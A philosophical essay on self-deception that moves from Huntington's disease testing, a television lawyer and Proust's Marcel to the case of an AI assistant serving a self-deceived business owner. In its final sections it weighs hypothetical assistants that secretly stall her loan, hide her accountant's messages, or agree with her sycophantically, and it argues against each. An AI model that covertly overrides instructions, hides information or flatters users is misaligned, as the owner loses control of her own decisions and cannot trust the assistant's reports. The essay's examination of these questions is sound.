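Most people who decline the test are probably not deceiving themselves. They estimate their risk fairly accurately and say they would rather not find out, much as Burke knowingly avoided the doctor. Hensman Moss and colleagues include the account of a 39-year-old man who had learned that his grandmother had the disease. He decided to wait until he and his partner wanted children before taking the test, then took it and learned that he carried the gene. There is no sign that he misled himself about anything.

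People also have practical reasons for refusing. According to *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 guide for hospital doctors, British insurers may ask for a predictive test result from anyone who wants more than £500,000 of cover. Someone who declines for this reason may not be avoiding the truth, and might take the test if it were anonymous.

In the North American study, the people most likely to be deceiving themselves were those who had unmistakable signs but said there was no chance that they carried the gene. Some of them, though, may have lost the ability to notice their symptoms. They were self-deceived only if they explained the symptoms away out of fear, and the study didn't record how they reached their answers. A person can also start out like Burke and become self-deceived later. Helen might openly decline the test at 30, then blame her clumsiness on tiredness at 45.

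Genetic counsellors don't try to find out which sort of refusal they face. *Recommendations for the predictive genetic test in Huntington's disease* (MacLeod, Tibben and colleagues, 2012), a set of international guidelines, leaves the decision about testing solely to the person concerned and advises clinics to ignore requests from relatives, employers and insurers. Doctors should not add the test to routine blood work without specific permission. Ethicists often say such rules protect a right not to know.

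This right can conflict with someone else's wish to know. A person whose grandparent had Huntington's has a 25 per cent risk. If that person tests positive, the parent in between, who may have chosen not to find out, must carry the gene too. The guidelines call for extreme care in such cases and for everyone involved to look for a solution, but they don't specify whose wish should prevail.

Counsellors question people who want the test more than people who don't, and people who never contact a clinic don't have to defend their decision to anyone. For *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026) observed 21 consultations with 15 patients in England and Wales. The counselling is supposed to be non-directive, meaning that patients define the problem and decide for themselves. But patients can't get the test without a specialist's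 help, and specialists repeatedly checked that they were sure. One patient, Susan, had lost her mother the year before. Her geneticist wrote to suggest she might consider waiting, and asked at the next appointment whether she still felt the same.

Questioning only one side makes sense because people can take the test later but can't forget a result. Oster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model and warn against accidentally revealing people's genetic status, since it may leave them worse off. This is a good argument for leaving the open refuser alone. It is less convincing for someone who has explained away a tremor, since that person has not knowingly accepted the drawbacks of staying ignorant. The guidelines mention people who don't acknowledge evident symptoms, but only to say that clinics should not automatically refuse them the test if they ask for it, and should give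 them extra support before and after.

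## Mistaking one's own desire: the lawyer who moved to California

Isern-Mas and Hannikainen open their study of how people use the term "self-deception" with the story of Rebecca, a character in the television series *Crazy Ex-Girlfriend*. She is a highly successful lawyer in New York who runs into Josh, her ex-boyfriend from summer camp. When he tells her that he is moving back to his home town in California, she impulsively quits her job and moves there too. She says she simply wants to live near the beach and be happy, but the audience can see that she wants Josh back. Rebecca could not take a test to find out why she moved, whereas Helen could take a blood test to find out whether she carries the gene.

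Rebecca's claim that she did not move to California for Josh could be false even if everything she says about liking the beach is true. Intentionalists would call her self-deceived only if she meant to mislead herself, whereas Mele would require only a motivated false belief.

Marcel Proust's novel *In Search of Lost Time* contains a more painful case. The narrator, often called Marcel, keeps his lover Albertine in his Paris apartment so that he can supervise her. At the start of *Grief and Oblivion*, a late chapter, Marcel has compared the mediocre pleasures Albertine gives him with all the desires she prevents him from satisfying, and has concluded that he no longer loves her. Then his servant Françoise tells him that Albertine has gone. He is in such anguish that he resolves to have her back by the evening, even if it takes half his fortune.

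### What changes when p is about oneself

Rebecca's evidence consists mostly of her own conduct and feelings, including what she would do and feel if things were different, whereas the mother could look in her son's room and Ellen could open the email. Rebecca can avoid awkward questions, such as why she chose this town, and still see as much of Josh as she likes. We therefore have to infer what she wants more from what she seeks out than from what she avoids.

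Avowing a desire can also help create it. The mother's denials have no effect on whether her son smokes cannabis, but if Rebecca tells everyone she came for the beach, she may start going there, make friends and come to love it, though that won't change why she moved. Schwitzgebel (2012) describes a more direct connection in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*. Being ready to say "I want X" is one of the dispositions typical of wanting X, so Rebecca's sincere readiness to say she wants the beach already brings her a little closer to wanting it. But he thinks such statements are only a small part of the most important attitudes, such as how much someone values a marriage.

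People who say that Rebecca's behaviour shows what she really wants need a rule for deciding which behaviour counts. Schwitzgebel rejects going only by what people sincerely endorse, because a man who treats women as stupid could then still congratulate himself on his egalitarian attitudes. He also rejects going only by outward behaviour, because that would ignore people's private thoughts and feelings. He counts sincere endorsements, outward behaviour, and private thoughts and feelings, and looks for a pattern across many situations.

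One of Schwitzgebel's examples comes from a conversation with a 19-year-old neighbour he calls Ethan. Ethan had an expensive new pickup truck and said he had to go to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year university. Schwitzgebel asks us to suppose that Ethan also put the truck first in the rest of his life. We could then say that he wanted the truck more than the education, whatever he said. The purchase alone would not have shown this, just as one impulsive move is not enough to show what Rebecca wants.

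### Knowing by reasoning and knowing by pain

In *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum (1988) uses Marcel's story to contrast two ways of finding out whether one loves somebody. One is calm self-examination, which led Marcel to the wrong answer. The other is a sudden reaction like his anguish. Nussbaum compares this reaction to the Stoics' "cataleptic" impression, which is so forceful that people cannot doubt it.

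The Marginalian's *How Do You Know That You Love Somebody?* (2017) quotes Nussbaum's argument at length. People mainly want to avoid pain, and Nussbaum thinks habit and reasoning both help them do so. Marcel is used to Albertine, so he doesn't notice how much he needs her. When he weighs her good and bad points, he assumes that enough of something else could make up for losing her, a comforting thought. But his anguish at losing her is unexpected and painful, so Nussbaum infers that it can't be a product of his efforts to comfort himself and must come from his real condition.

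This inference is unreliable, because people also deceive themselves into painful beliefs, as the jealous husband does. Marcel once mistakenly opened a letter meant for someone else in his building and concluded from it that an earlier mistress was planning to leave him. The shock also doesn't stop him from deceiving himself. Albertine writes in her farewell letter that her mind is made up, but he decides that she doesn't mean it and is only trying to get him to marry her.

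Even if the anguish reveals something, it may not be love. People can be distressed at losing someone because they are jealous or used to having the person around. Marcel notices that habit, which had made Albertine seem unimportant, now makes her absence unbearable. He also observes that a woman who has left seems more interesting because she now has a life he knows nothing about. So her departure may have created some of his longing rather than revealed it.

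Nussbaum herself asks whether Marcel's sudden reaction is really love of Albertine, since what he feels is a wound in himself. He later concludes that his love was less a love for Albertine than a love in him. Nussbaum treats this as another form of self-protection, because it lets him think he doesn't depend on anybody.

Kubala (2016) argues in *Love and Transience in Proust* that the novel also contains a less self-absorbed view of love. Marcel knows a good deal about Albertine, including her habit of using a single action to please several people. He says he might have loved another woman in the same way, but not just any other. This makes it more likely that he misses Albertine in particular rather than just having someone there, though he could also feel possessive about her in particular.

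Nussbaum also points out that someone who is suffering can't see where love begins and ends. In her analogy, a creature that lives only in the sea doesn't know the sea as well as one that also lives on land. To understand his love, Marcel would have to take account of his indifference as well as his anguish. Proust's narrator similarly thinks we should begin with the intellect and let it learn from experience when to defer to other powers. If Marcel noticed that he became desperate every time Albertine threatened to leave, he could reasonably infer from those reactions that he should distrust the calm in which he decides he doesn't love her.

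Nussbaum also thinks that Marcel's suffering partly constitutes his love, and that it involves both "discovery and creation". Before Albertine left, he was already disposed to suffer if he lost her, but by denying his love he had almost extinguished it for a time. "I no longer love Albertine" may therefore have been closer to the truth that morning than his later anguish suggests. Schwitzgebel's account also allows this, since he suggests that a proneness that never shows itself might not be enough for love.

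### An unacknowledged desire, a biased reading or something in between

On the simplest account, Rebecca moved because she wanted Josh, but she believes that this wasn't her reason. Her desire doesn't contradict her belief, so there is no static puzzle. The dispute over whether Ellen was wrong about her marks or about her own beliefs also hardly applies here, because p is about Rebecca's own motive. Anyone who thinks she falsely believes p must therefore agree that she is mistaken about herself.

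Mele's account also explains how she came to be mistaken. It would be embarrassing to have given up a career for a boyfriend from summer camp, so she has a motive to believe p. When friends ask why she moved, she may think of long days at the office and how good the sun feels. These could be honest memories, but they don't explain why she picked this town. She could have moved to many places on the California coast, and she chose the one where she knew Josh would be. This is strong but not conclusive evidence for not-p, because she might have been desperate to leave New York and seized on the first place anyone mentioned.

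Both accounts assume that Rebecca had a definite desire, which she could be wrong about. Crane and Farkas question assumptions of this kind in *The Limits of the Doxastic* (2022). In one of their examples, you want something to drink but aren't sure what. You try one drink, then another, and feel at once that the second is what you wanted all along. Perhaps you did want that particular drink, or perhaps it satisfied a vaguer desire. Crane and Farkas think there may be no fact about which is true, and that the same can apply to someone's reason for a decision.

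Maybe when Josh told Rebecca his plans, she just felt a strong wish for a different life, with Josh, California and the sun in it. If she says a year later that she came for Josh, she may be partly discovering her reason and partly making up her mind about it. But this is less plausible if she would have followed him to any town. That would be a clear case of discovery, and Crane and Farkas accept that such cases exist.

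Schwitzgebel would describe Rebecca's desires as he does Laura's beliefs about Paul. In his *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), a dieter tempted by chocolate cake is in between wanting to eat it and not wanting to. He feels an urge to eat it, but looks away and sincerely says that he wants to refrain. Rebecca could be in a similar state about Josh if her heart leapt whenever he texted but she never pictured him in her future. Her desire for the beach could be weaker still. If the thought of the sea delights her but she never goes there or plans to, she may have only what Schwitzgebel calls a "wraith" of a desire, a feeling with no connection to her other dispositions.

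In-between desires are less useful to philosophers than in-between beliefs. It is puzzling to say that Laura believes both that Paul is faithful and that he isn't, but people often have conflicting desires. As Schwitzgebel acknowledges, we could say that the dieter wants to eat the cake and wants to resist it. We also can't tell from a description of Rebecca's present dispositions whether p is true, because p is about what made her move. We would need to know what she would have done if Josh had named a different town or said he was staying in New York.

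### Deceiving oneself into a desire

So far the question has been what Rebecca believes about her desires. Funkhouser's *Practical Self-Deception* (2012) argues that people can also deceive themselves into desires, emotions, values and ways of life. He gives an example of each:

- A young man who is attracted to men wants to be attracted to women instead, and directs his thoughts towards them.
- A woman whose mother has died, and who has lost her job, forces herself to smile and tells herself that things are fine. She does well for a while, then bursts into tears.
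- A boy who loves drawing learns from his father that art is worthless for a man. He takes up business interests and now calls art a waste of time, but catches himself doodling.
- A doctor whose parents pushed her into medicine suppresses her doubts by concentrating on the value of helping the sick.

Funkhouser proposes five conditions that he thinks come close to defining every kind of self-deception. The person has a motive to be in some state, is in a state that conflicts with it, and lacks adequate reason for the desired state. The person then uses deceptive means to bring it about, such as suppressing doubts or attending only to what favours it, and at least partly succeeds. The boy, for example, may only "half-value" business, as a self-deceived wife may half-believe that her husband is faithful.

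Pedrini objects that beliefs still come first, because the young man must believe he is attracted to women for his self-deception to work. Funkhouser replies that the belief is often a result of the process. The grieving woman forces her smiles partly because she doesn't believe she is happy. If she does become happier, she will probably believe, correctly, that she is.

Wanting to believe that one has a desire is different from wanting to have it, and Rebecca might want both, a possibility the other accounts of her leave out. Suppose she would like to be someone who chooses where to live for her own sake, so she takes surfing lessons, covers her walls with pictures of the sea, and pushes away thoughts of Josh. If this works, "I'm here for the beach" will become a true explanation of why she stays.

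This may not always be deception. People often acquire tastes on purpose, for example by listening to opera until they like it, without deceiving themselves about anything. Funkhouser would say that Rebecca differs from them if she has to suppress or distort reasons against the desire she is trying to acquire. But if she openly said, "I came for Josh, and I'm trying to love the beach instead," it would be odd to call her self-deceived, even if she pushed away thoughts of him. The doctor, too, seems self-deceived mainly because she won't face her doubts about medicine. Funkhouser is probably right that the aim can be a new desire, but the process still seems to count as self-deception only if people mislead themselves about something.

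### Choices that would separate her desires

Rebecca's move fits a desire for Josh, a desire to escape her old life and a desire for sun and sea. We could learn more from later choices in which these desires favour different options. The table shows what she would probably do if one desire mattered much more to her than the others.

| Choice | Mainly wants Josh | Mainly wants to escape | Mainly wants the beach |
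|---|---|---|---|
| Josh moves to a cold inland city | Looks for a reason to follow him | Stays | Stays |
| A cheap flat comes up on the seafront, two hours from Josh | Turns it down | Has no strong preference | Takes it |
| A local firm offers her the same long hours as in New York | Accepts if it lets her stay near him | Refuses | Accepts if she can still get to the beach |

None of these choices alone would settle the matter. If Josh moved away after a year and she stayed, she might still have come for him and since made a life of her own. She might also stay to protect p, because following him a second time would make it hard to keep saying that she had not moved for Josh. An observer could allow for this by looking at what she does when she has a respectable excuse to follow him. Suppose that soon after Josh leaves for Chicago, she receives two equally good job offers, one in Chicago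 and one in Boston, and could take either without admitting anything. If she chose Chicago but said it was because she had always wanted to live by a lake, her choice the next time he moved would provide further evidence.

If she kept choosing the city where Josh was and gave a new reason each time, it would be hard to deny that her desire for him influenced where she lived. She could still have enjoyed the beach, and she might also wish she didn't want him.

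## Which attitude an AI assistant should serve: the business owner

Someone curious about what Rebecca wants can wait to see where she moves next, but an assistant with instructions to carry out today can't. Van Leeuwen's self-deceived business woman, whom we can call Ruth, shows why this matters. There are signs that her business will fail, and she is intelligent enough to understand them. But she wants it to succeed and would be ashamed if it didn't. After one good day of sales, she says things are picking up. She avoids her accountant and takes out a loan, because she thinks profits will come soon. Here p is "my business is recovering" and not-p is "my business is failing".

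Now suppose that Ruth has an AI assistant that handles her mail and accounts. She has left three messages from her accountant unread, and she asks the assistant to send off the loan application. Its records suggest that the business has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. It could follow any of four policies:

- **A:** It acts on her avowal and sends the application.
- **B:** It infers from the unread messages that she knows the business is failing, and quietly stalls the loan.
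- **C:** It infers from the unread messages that she wants not to know, so it hides them and sends the application.
- **D:** It states the figures once, asks whether she still wants the loan, and does as she decides.

### One inbox, two revealed attitudes

B and C both claim to follow Ruth's revealed attitude, the one her conduct suggests. B infers from the unread messages that she believes the business is failing, and assumes that she would rather not borrow money she can't repay. C infers that she doesn't want to hear bad news, and acts on that desire. The assistant can't serve both attitudes for long. If it stalls the loan, Ruth will ring the bank and start asking the questions she has been avoiding. If it hides the messages, she will borrow the money and be even less likely to find out that she shouldn't.

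Funkhouser's 2005 argument supports the diagnosis behind B, but a suspicion would be enough to explain why Ruth avoids her accountant, as it was in Ellen's case. Even if Funkhouser is right about what Ruth believes, it doesn't follow that anyone may act on that belief behind her back.

Applying for the loan is part of her conduct too. Suppose the loan would be worth +40 to her if the business survives and −60 if it doesn't. Taking it then makes sense only if the chance of survival is above 60 per cent. If nothing else matters to her, her application suggests that she is at least that confident. Confidence of 70 per cent would explain the application and leave enough doubt to explain why she avoids the accountant. So A can also claim to follow her revealed attitude, while B has to disregard the loan application, which is the riskiest thing she does.

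However, we can't infer her confidence from the loan application unless we know what she wants. Perhaps she thinks the business has only a 30 per cent chance, but the loan would keep her six employees in work for another year. At those odds the loan loses her 30 on average, so she would be right to apply if keeping them on was worth more than 30 to her. A hopeful owner who cares only about money and a clear-sighted owner who cares about her staff could therefore make the same application. Both might also leave the accountant's messages unread, the hopeful owner because she fears what is in them and the clear-sighted owner because she already knows.

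There is some evidence that assistants serve people better by learning from their choices than from their instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent received the person's choices and another the instructions, and both predicted what the person would choose from 13 new pairs. The agent given the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, the agent given the instructions 71 per cent, and an agent given no information about the person 65 per cent. The instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When an AI model wrote instructions based on the same 13 choices, the agent following them was right 73 per cent of the time.

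This doesn't settle what to do about Ruth. People in the experiment knew the odds of each lottery, but Ruth may be wrong about the odds she faces. Ellis and Huang also scored the agents by how well they matched people's later choices. An agent that copied Ruth perfectly would ignore the accountant's next message and apply for the next loan, and it would get full marks. Ellis and Huang leave open what happens when people say one thing and choose another, since it may then be unclear what they truly prefer.

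The experiment did include a milder conflict, in which a person's choices and instructions led to different predictions. In these cases, an agent given both followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time if it was built on Anthropic's Claude, and 49 per cent if it was built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two assistants with identical records might therefore treat Ruth differently. Asking her which evidence to use might not help either. When people in the experiment had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, and one was better, only 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing.

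### What the policies are worth

We can compare the policies using made-up numbers. With a 30 per cent chance of survival, A is worth 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 60 = −30 on average. B is worth 0, because Ruth gets no loan. For D, we assume that hearing the figures causes her distress worth −5, and that 60 per cent of owners in her position would then withdraw, so D is worth 0.4 × (−30) − 5 = −17. C leads to the same loan as A but spares her any worry that the unread messages cause. That relief would have to be worth 13 for C to match D, and 30 for C to match B.

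So far B looks best. But Ruth may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that a customer has promised her a large order over the phone. Let q be the probability that she has good private grounds of this kind, and suppose they would raise the chance of survival to 80 per cent. The loan would then be worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = +20. Under D she would go ahead and end up with +15, since the figures would still upset her. Taking both possibilities into account:

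- A is worth 20q − 30(1 − q) = 50q − 30.
- B is worth 0.
- D is worth 15q − 17(1 − q) = 32q − 17.

| Chance that Ruth has good private grounds (q) | A | B | D | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | −17 | B |
| 0.3 | −15 | 0 | −7.4 | B |
| 0.55 | −2.5 | 0 | +0.6 | D |
| 0.65 | +2.5 | 0 | +3.8 | D |
| 0.8 | +10 | 0 | +8.6 | A |

D beats A when q is below 0.72, and B beats D when q is below 0.53. These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the figures persuaded every owner who lacked good grounds, for instance, D would overtake B at q = 0.25. B would still win at low values of q, because it avoids both the bad loan and the distress. So anyone who thinks B is wrong even when Ruth probably has no good grounds needs a reason that this calculation leaves out. Possible reasons are that the decision is hers to make, that she needs to be able to trust her assistant, or that the assistant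 is likely to misjudge her.

### Doing as she says

The case for A is that Ruth is an adult who has given a clear and sincere instruction about her own business. She will bear most of the consequences, and she may know more about her customers than the accounts show. Most people would soon tire of an assistant that questioned every payment.

Ruth's optimism might even help the business. The psychologist Shelley Taylor has argued that positive illusions make people more successful, partly because people who expect to succeed are more likely to. Van Leeuwen replies that a belief that makes itself true in this way isn't an illusion, let alone self-deception. If Ruth's cheerfulness brought in enough customers to save the business, she would have been right. But false beliefs usually get in the way of what people want. If Ruth thinks sales have recovered, she won't cut her costs or look for a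 buyer while the business is still worth something.

An assistant that sends the application without comment may also strengthen her belief. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate what they do. The models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. One data set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

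Cheng and Lee's group then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right", were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

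The study looked at quarrels, not loans. Because every model either endorsed or criticised, we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral model, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a problem for A. Ruth's assistant keeps her accounts, so if it sends the application without comment, she could reasonably assume that the figures look all right.

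Developers have a commercial reason to build assistants that follow A, since people like being agreed with. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), summarises an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more thoughtful answers. The third chatbot, which had no special instructions, had much the same effect as the validating one. Lee points out that Hall and Hart measured enjoyment and engagement after a single conversation, not whether anyone made a better decision.

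Training on approval can push a model in this direction. According to Lee, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more flattering. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Even if people choose agreeable assistants, it doesn't follow that developers should provide them, because, as with Ruth, what people choose may conflict with what they say they want. People say they want AI to be truthful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, but warns that they may prefer something else once they start talking to an AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic,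 a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

These choices don't show that people prefer agreement to truth. Stanford (2026) reports that participants in research by Cheng and Lee's group rated the sycophantic and the critical AI as equally objective. Someone who thinks a flatterer is impartial may choose the flatterer because she wants an impartial opinion. Her choice is then based on a false belief, as Ruth's choice of the loan may be.

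### Hiding the messages

Ruth seems to have a weaker claim not to know than Helen does, though C might seem kinder than A because Ruth has shown that she doesn't want to read the messages. People at risk of Huntington's have a recognised right not to know, and Helen can refuse the test openly and would miss no treatment by refusing. Ruth could act on her accountant's advice, and other people have an interest in whether she gets it. Her employees might want to start looking for other jobs, and the bank would like to know whether it will be repaid.

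Ruth also has not asked the assistant to hide anything. If she told it to keep the accountant's messages out of sight until Friday, it could do so without deceiving her, because she would know they were there. Under C, she may think that the accountant has stopped writing and there is nothing to worry about.

It would not help either if the assistant told her only true things. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a perfectly rational person who talks to a chatbot about a claim the person is unsure of. In each round, the person states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence. A factual but sycophantic chatbot reports whichever true piece best supports that opinion, while an impartial one picks at random. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of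 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the person became at least 99 per cent confident of something false.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often with a factual chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies. It was much rarer when the person knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but knowing this didn't fully protect her. Selected truths did more harm than invented evidence to someone who had been warned. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selection is harder to detect.

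We can adapt their numbers to Ruth. Suppose two reports about the business arrive each day and she reads one of them. Each report has a 60 per cent chance of being good news if the business is recovering, and 40 per cent if it is failing. A good report multiplies her odds that the business is recovering by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a bad one divides them by 1.5. If she starts undecided, she will be 99 per cent sure of a recovery once she has read 12 more good reports than bad ones.

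If the business is failing and the assistant picks a report at random, Ruth will see more bad news than good and will probably learn the truth. If the assistant instead shows her a good report whenever there is one, she will see good news more often than bad. At least one of the day's two reports will be good on 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of days, so the good reports she sees will outnumber the bad ones by 0.28 a day on average. After about 43 days, she will be 99 per cent sure that her failing business is recovering. Every report she reads is true, but she wrongly assumes that she is seeing a fair sample.

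An owner could end up this badly wrong without deceiving herself. Ruth is better protected when she avoids the messages herself than under C, which takes away the warning she gets from seeing that her accountant has written three times. When the avoidance is her own, she can also open the messages whenever she likes.

C also changes who is to blame. Van Leeuwen argues that when Jeff, a politician, sincerely believes his campaign manager's misleading report, the manager is to blame for the false attack that follows. Van Leeuwen thinks self-deceivers are usually responsible for what they do, even if they never intended to deceive themselves, much as people are responsible for bad posture they could have corrected. Ruth is largely at fault if she ignores her accountant and loses the bank's money, but if her assistant has hidden the accountant's warnings, much of the blame shifts to whoever designed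 it to do that.

### Stalling the loan

B would save Ruth from a loan that will probably ruin her, and she might be grateful later. If she knows deep down that the business is failing, B could even claim to act on her better judgement.

The assistant may have misjudged Ruth. She may have left the messages unread because she has already spoken to the accountant on the phone, or because they have fallen out over his fees. Misjudgements alone don't defeat B, since the sum already allows for them. Suppose that 30 out of 100 owners with records like Ruth's have good reasons that the assistant doesn't know about. By stalling every loan, the assistant deprives those 30 of 20 each, or 600 in total, but saves the other 70 from losing 30 each, or 2,100. But B keeps the assistant from finding out which owners have such reasons. Ruth would know to mention the promised order only if she knew that the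 assistant had doubts about the loan, as she would under D.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. When the money doesn't arrive, Ruth will ring the bank and learn that it never received an application. She will then ask the assistant what happened, and it will have to confess or lie. If she finds out, she will have to check everything else it does for her, and may go back to doing her own accounts. At q = 0.3, B is ahead of D by 7.4. A 50 per cent chance of discovery would eliminate that lead if discovery left her 15 worse off. Discovery would harm other people too, because owners of healthy businesses who heard the story would wonder whether their own assistants were carrying out instructions.

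Even if Ruth would never find out, the business and the decision would still be hers. A defender of B could answer that we respect people's decisions because they reflect what those people believe and want, and that a decision based on self-deception doesn't. This argument has some force, but it supports giving Ruth the figures more than it supports deciding for her. It is also hard to reconcile with holding her responsible for ignoring her accountant. If she is capable enough of facing the facts to be at fault for avoiding them, the assistant can put them to her.

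An assistant can sometimes refuse an instruction without following B. If the application required Ruth to state that sales were rising, but the accounts showed they were falling, the assistant could decline to send the false statement to the bank and tell her why. She could then correct the form or send it herself.

Ruth could also authorise something like B in advance. In a calmer month she might tell the assistant, "If I ever try to borrow money after sales have fallen for three months running, hold the application for a week and remind me that I asked you to." By delaying the loan, the assistant would then be following one of her avowals, and she would know about the delay. She might still override it, but an instruction she gave before she had anything to hide from herself is better evidence of what she wants than three unread messages.

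### Stating the figures once

D causes Ruth some distress and leaves the decision to her. How much it helps her depends on how often owners change their minds when they hear the figures. If owners have no private grounds and a proportion w of them withdraw, D is worth 30w − 35. It beats A only if more than one in six withdraw, and if none do, it upsets them all without any benefit.

It isn't clear that as many as 60 per cent would withdraw. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. But in a South Korean government survey that Lee describes, 17.8 per cent of 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counselling said they had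 followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. Some of them may already have been about to leave.

Neither result is much evidence about Ruth. People deciding how much to give away had made no factual mistake for an adviser to correct, whereas the figures bear directly on whether Ruth can repay the loan. An experiment on political opinions is closer to her case in one respect, because it looked at how sure people were. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, chatbots that agreed with people made them more certain of their views, and chatbots that disagreed made them less certain. A drop in certainty might be enough to give Ruth reason to withdraw, which she has once her confidence falls below 60 per cent.

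The assistant would have to choose the figures carefully. Van Leeuwen describes four ways in which people keep up a self-deceptive belief, and each suggests something about how to present them:

- They attend to a teaspoon of favourable evidence and ignore a mountain of the unfavourable kind. Ruth dwells on her one good day, so the assistant should give her the totals for the year.
- They treat the pattern as the exception. A man who is drunk most nights may regard his sober nights as typical. If Ruth says that the bad months were unusual, it would help to tell her that there were nine of them out of twelve.
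- They quietly redefine a word. Someone who does badly in a history test may decide that a person can be erudite without knowing much history. Ruth could do the same with "recovering", so the assistant should say how much money the business is losing and avoid arguing about the word.
- They demand much stronger evidence against a belief than for it. Before she looks at next month's sales, the assistant could ask her what result would change her mind.

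Giving equal space to both sides wouldn't be enough. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures sycophancy by comparing how many considerations a chatbot raises for and against what the person is already inclined to do. That test is sensible for finely balanced decisions. But if most of the evidence points to failure, listing three hopeful facts and three worrying ones would mislead Ruth about her chances, much as C would.

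The assistant should also describe the pattern without saying what the owner believes, as Schwitzgebel recommends for people like Laura. It could tell her, "You have three unread messages from your accountant, and the business has lost money in nine of the last twelve months." Telling her "You know this business is failing" would be guessing at what she believes, and she would probably deny it.

At least one developer, Anthropic, measures its models by a standard that favours D over A and C. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of looking for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly "regardless of what a person wants to hear". By this measure, 9 per cent of the conversations were sycophantic, but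 the figure was 25 per cent for those about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Self-deception may be especially common on such subjects, where people care a great deal about the answer and can't easily check it.

Developers can probably reduce sycophancy. Lee reports on a study of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with users who had delusions. Instructing the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut replies that affirmed the delusion by 73.8 per cent. The study involved no real users, so we don't know whether people would have been better off or would have looked for a more agreeable chatbot.

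Frankness settles what the assistant should tell Ruth, but not whether it should then send the application. According to D, the assistant should send it if she still wants the loan, but doesn't have to pretend to agree with her. Stating the figures only once limits the distress and avoids wearing her down until she gives in. The assistant would have reason to raise the subject again if something changed, such as her largest customer cancelling an order.

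The assistant may also learn more from her reply than it did from her inbox. If she mentions the promised order, the loan may be a good idea. If she says that she expects to lose the money but wants to keep her staff on for another year, she isn't deceiving herself about the business. If she says, "It'll be fine, just send it," and changes the subject, she probably is deceiving herself, but under D the assistant still sends the application. Such owners account for 12 of the 17 units that D loses when nobody has good private grounds. The assistant could offer to wait until they have spoken to their accountants, and some might accept.
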